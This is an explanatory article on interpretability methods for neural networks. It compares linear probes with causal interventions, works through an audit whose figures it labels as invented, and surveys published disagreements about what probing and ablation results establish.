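*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that recorded activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an edit. If an edit moves the activation along a direction in which the recorded activations never vary, two networks can have the same activations and outputs on every recorded input but respond to the edit in opposite ways. Every probe weight, mean difference and correlation would be the same for both, so distinguishing them requires gradients or interventions.

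They also show that the change a linear probe predicts can differ from the first-order effect of an edit for three reasons:

- If the output is curved, the slope that the probe fits across prompts differs from the average gradient.
- When the probe's score changes on ordinary text, other coordinates change with it, but the edit may leave those coordinates alone.
- The size of the edit may vary with the gradient, for example if a feature is active mainly on prompts where the model is insensitive to it.

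Guo and colleagues tested the predictions by ablating single sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Where the ablation had an effect, gradients predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens, and such cases presumably counted as misses. The low figure for probes therefore doesn't mean that they usually predicted the opposite sign.

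### An audit with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A model with 4,096-dimensional activations chooses between singular and plural verbs. A researcher trains probes for grammatical number on separate samples of sentences, runs several interchange searches on other sentences, and tests ablations on 2,000 more.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between probes with different seeds | 0.60 |
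| Cosine between causal directions with different seeds | 0.90 |
| Cosine between a probe and a causal direction | 0.30 |
| Typical cosine between random directions | 0.016 |
| Accuracy lost by ablating the probe's direction | 2 points |
| Accuracy lost by ablating the causal direction | 30 points |
| Accuracy lost by ablating a random direction | 0.1 points |

The overlap is about 19 times the chance level. Uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat, so the researcher also refits the probe to 1,000 sets of shuffled labels. If none of those probes has a cosine above 0.11 with the causal direction, chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap.

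Noise explains only part of the gap. The correction gives 0.30/√(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.41, an angle of 66° instead of 73°. The researcher can check the correction by averaging ten probes, which should raise the cosine with a single causal direction to about 0.375. If it stays at 0.30, the seeds don't differ by independent noise and the correction doesn't apply. The corrected value describes the directions that the two methods would return with unlimited data. The researcher needs the uncorrected 0.30 to predict what this edit will do.

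The loss of 2 points is a net loss of 40 correct answers. If 60 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the loss is 1.1 to 2.9 points, so the effect is real. It is only a fifteenth as large as the causal direction's effect.

The drop in accuracy is also about as large as the overlap alone would produce. Suppose p·h and c·h again vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3. Ablating the probe's direction then shrinks the causal component by 9%, and 9% of 30 points is 2.7 points. Accuracy rarely falls in exact proportion to the causal component, because a small change flips only the closest decisions. The margin is therefore a better measure for this comparison.

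The overlap is clearly above chance and clearly below the agreement within either method. For the table of claims, it counts as low. Since the ablation has an effect, the next step is to split the probe's direction.

### Splitting the probe's direction

If the rows of U are an orthonormal basis of the causal subspace, the part of the probe's direction p inside that subspace is p∥ = UᵀUp, and the remainder is p⊥ = p − p∥. In the audit, p∥ is 0.30c. The remainder has length 0.95 and accounts for 91% of p's squared length.

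With mean replacement, ablating the probe's direction adds −sp to the activation, where s = p·(h − h̄). The researcher applies −sp∥ and −sp⊥ in separate runs, without rescaling either vector. Rescaling p∥ to length one would turn it into c, and ablating c would only reproduce the 30-point loss. Two invented outcomes lead to different claims:

| Edit | Accuracy lost if the shared part matters | Accuracy lost if the remainder matters |
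|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Shared part | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Remainder | 0.1 points | 1.8 points |

If the shared part causes the loss, the researcher can claim that the probe's direction affects the verb through its overlap with the causal direction. The probe is still a valid detector, but most of its direction has no measurable effect at this layer and position. It would be wrong to say the probe found the direction the model uses for number.

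If the remainder causes the loss, the search missed something that the output depends on. It could be a second copy of the subject's number, a correlated property or a source of general damage. The edit along the remainder is about three times as long as the edit along the shared part, so it needs random controls of the same length. An interchange along p⊥ between sentences that differ only in number would then test whether the remainder carries number. If the verb switches as it should, the researcher can search again among directions orthogonal to c.

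It is also possible that the whole edit does harm but neither part does alone. That would suggest that each part can compensate for the other.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to a probe for cars, removing its component along the second probe, which they had trained on false positives. When they generated images to match the corrected probe, roads and vegetation were far less prominent.

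The closest published equivalent of the full test is by Tiwari and colleagues, who compared the features their truth probe shares with the model's gradients to the features best aligned with the probe. Removing the 16 shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the 16 best-aligned ones, even though it took away less of the activation's length (5.7% versus 13.9%), so the size of the edits does not explain the result.

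### What to report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks researchers to report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in enough detail for an auditor to recompute the statistics. A comparison of directions should include:

- the probe's estimator and penalty, the size of the penalty relative to the activations' variance, and how the researcher chose it;
- which seeds varied (data sample, probe, intervention search or model training) and how many of each;
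- the agreement between runs of each method, preferably runs that share no examples;
- both overlap measures, meaning the ordinary cosine or principal angles and the correlation between scores;
- the baselines for the overlap and for the effect;
- effect sizes with intervals, including side effects on unrelated text;
- the model, layer, token positions and kinds of input that the results cover.

Random directions are the usual baseline for effects, but they don't represent any property. Galeone and colleagues therefore used ten directions between irrelevant pairs of tokens as well as 100 random directions. They called a direction causally relevant only if its effect was significantly larger than those of both sets.

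An interval can also mislead if the researcher checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that remain valid under such monitoring. To use them, the researcher must first define the quantity being estimated as the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. A 2-point loss under mean replacement and a 2-point loss under interchange are therefore estimates of different quantities.

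### Where published advice disagrees

Most published advice is to combine probes with interventions, because either can mislead on its own. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two methods can disagree in either way in vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the objects' tokens, but transplanting those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, transplants changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

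Probes may be enough for some questions. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) test whether a model has learned to represent the hidden states behind its training text, such as a robot's position after each command in a program. They compare a probe's accuracy on the real states with its accuracy on the states that different rules would have produced. If the alternative states are a fair baseline, which roughly means they are at least as easy to probe, higher accuracy on the real states is evidence that the model learned them. This doesn't show that the model uses those states to choose its next word. The method is also hard to apply to grammar, because nobody knows what English text would look like if a noun such as "dog" were an adverb instead.

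Researchers disagree more about what a successful intervention establishes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish association, intervention and counterfactual claims, and argue that evidence for one does not support the next. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer. An intervention can show that editing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the edited part is the refusal mechanism. They also argue that an average effect does not establish that a component is necessary. Establishing necessity would require knowing what the model would have done on a particular input without the component, and that requires a causal model of what stays fixed.

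*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is less strict. It steered six language models along a direction for correctness, which changed their error rates by 2.8 to 10.0 points, and concluded that the direction takes part in producing the output. It called the direction "necessary" because erasing it also had an effect. It used DAS for a separate claim, that the causal effect fits into at most five dimensions, since steering along one direction can't show how many dimensions are involved.

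Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger for claims about concepts than for claims about activations. If the network is deterministic, rerunning a prompt without a component shows exactly what the network would have done under that edit. It doesn't show that the edit removed only the representation of correctness. The result therefore supports the claim that ablating this direction changes the answer, but not the claim that the representation of correctness is necessary for the answer.

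Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could imply more than the method supports. This share is uncertain, because a language model made the original ratings, and seven models that rated the same claims separately gave figures from 34% to 66%. The raters' codebook classes "encodes", one of the most common words, as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for authors classes it as a claim of association. It is safer to write "a probe can decode number here" or "editing this direction changes the verb".

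In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. An ablation, for example, assumes that the edit removed all of the concept's representation. If it didn't, the lack of an effect may mean only that the representation is spread more widely than the edit reached. None of the 30 papers in their larger survey had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, but a smaller survey that also searched the main text of ten papers found none either. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate.

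The most permissive position comes from work on DAS. *Interpretability at Scale* lets researchers call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network if the algorithm's variables and the matching parts of the network respond to interventions in the same way. This standard is untenable without limits on the map between network and algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Even with a linear map, the claim is narrower than "faithful" suggests. In their reply to Makelov's team, Wu and colleagues say that the framework cannot establish that a network and a program have the same structure, only that the tested interventions don't distinguish them.

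A pragmatic alternative, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda's team, is to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. For some tasks, such as flagging likely errors, a probe doesn't need to match a direction the model uses, but it does need testing on the kinds of text it will be used on. Anyone who plans to change the model's behaviour by editing the probe's direction also needs evidence from interventions on those texts.
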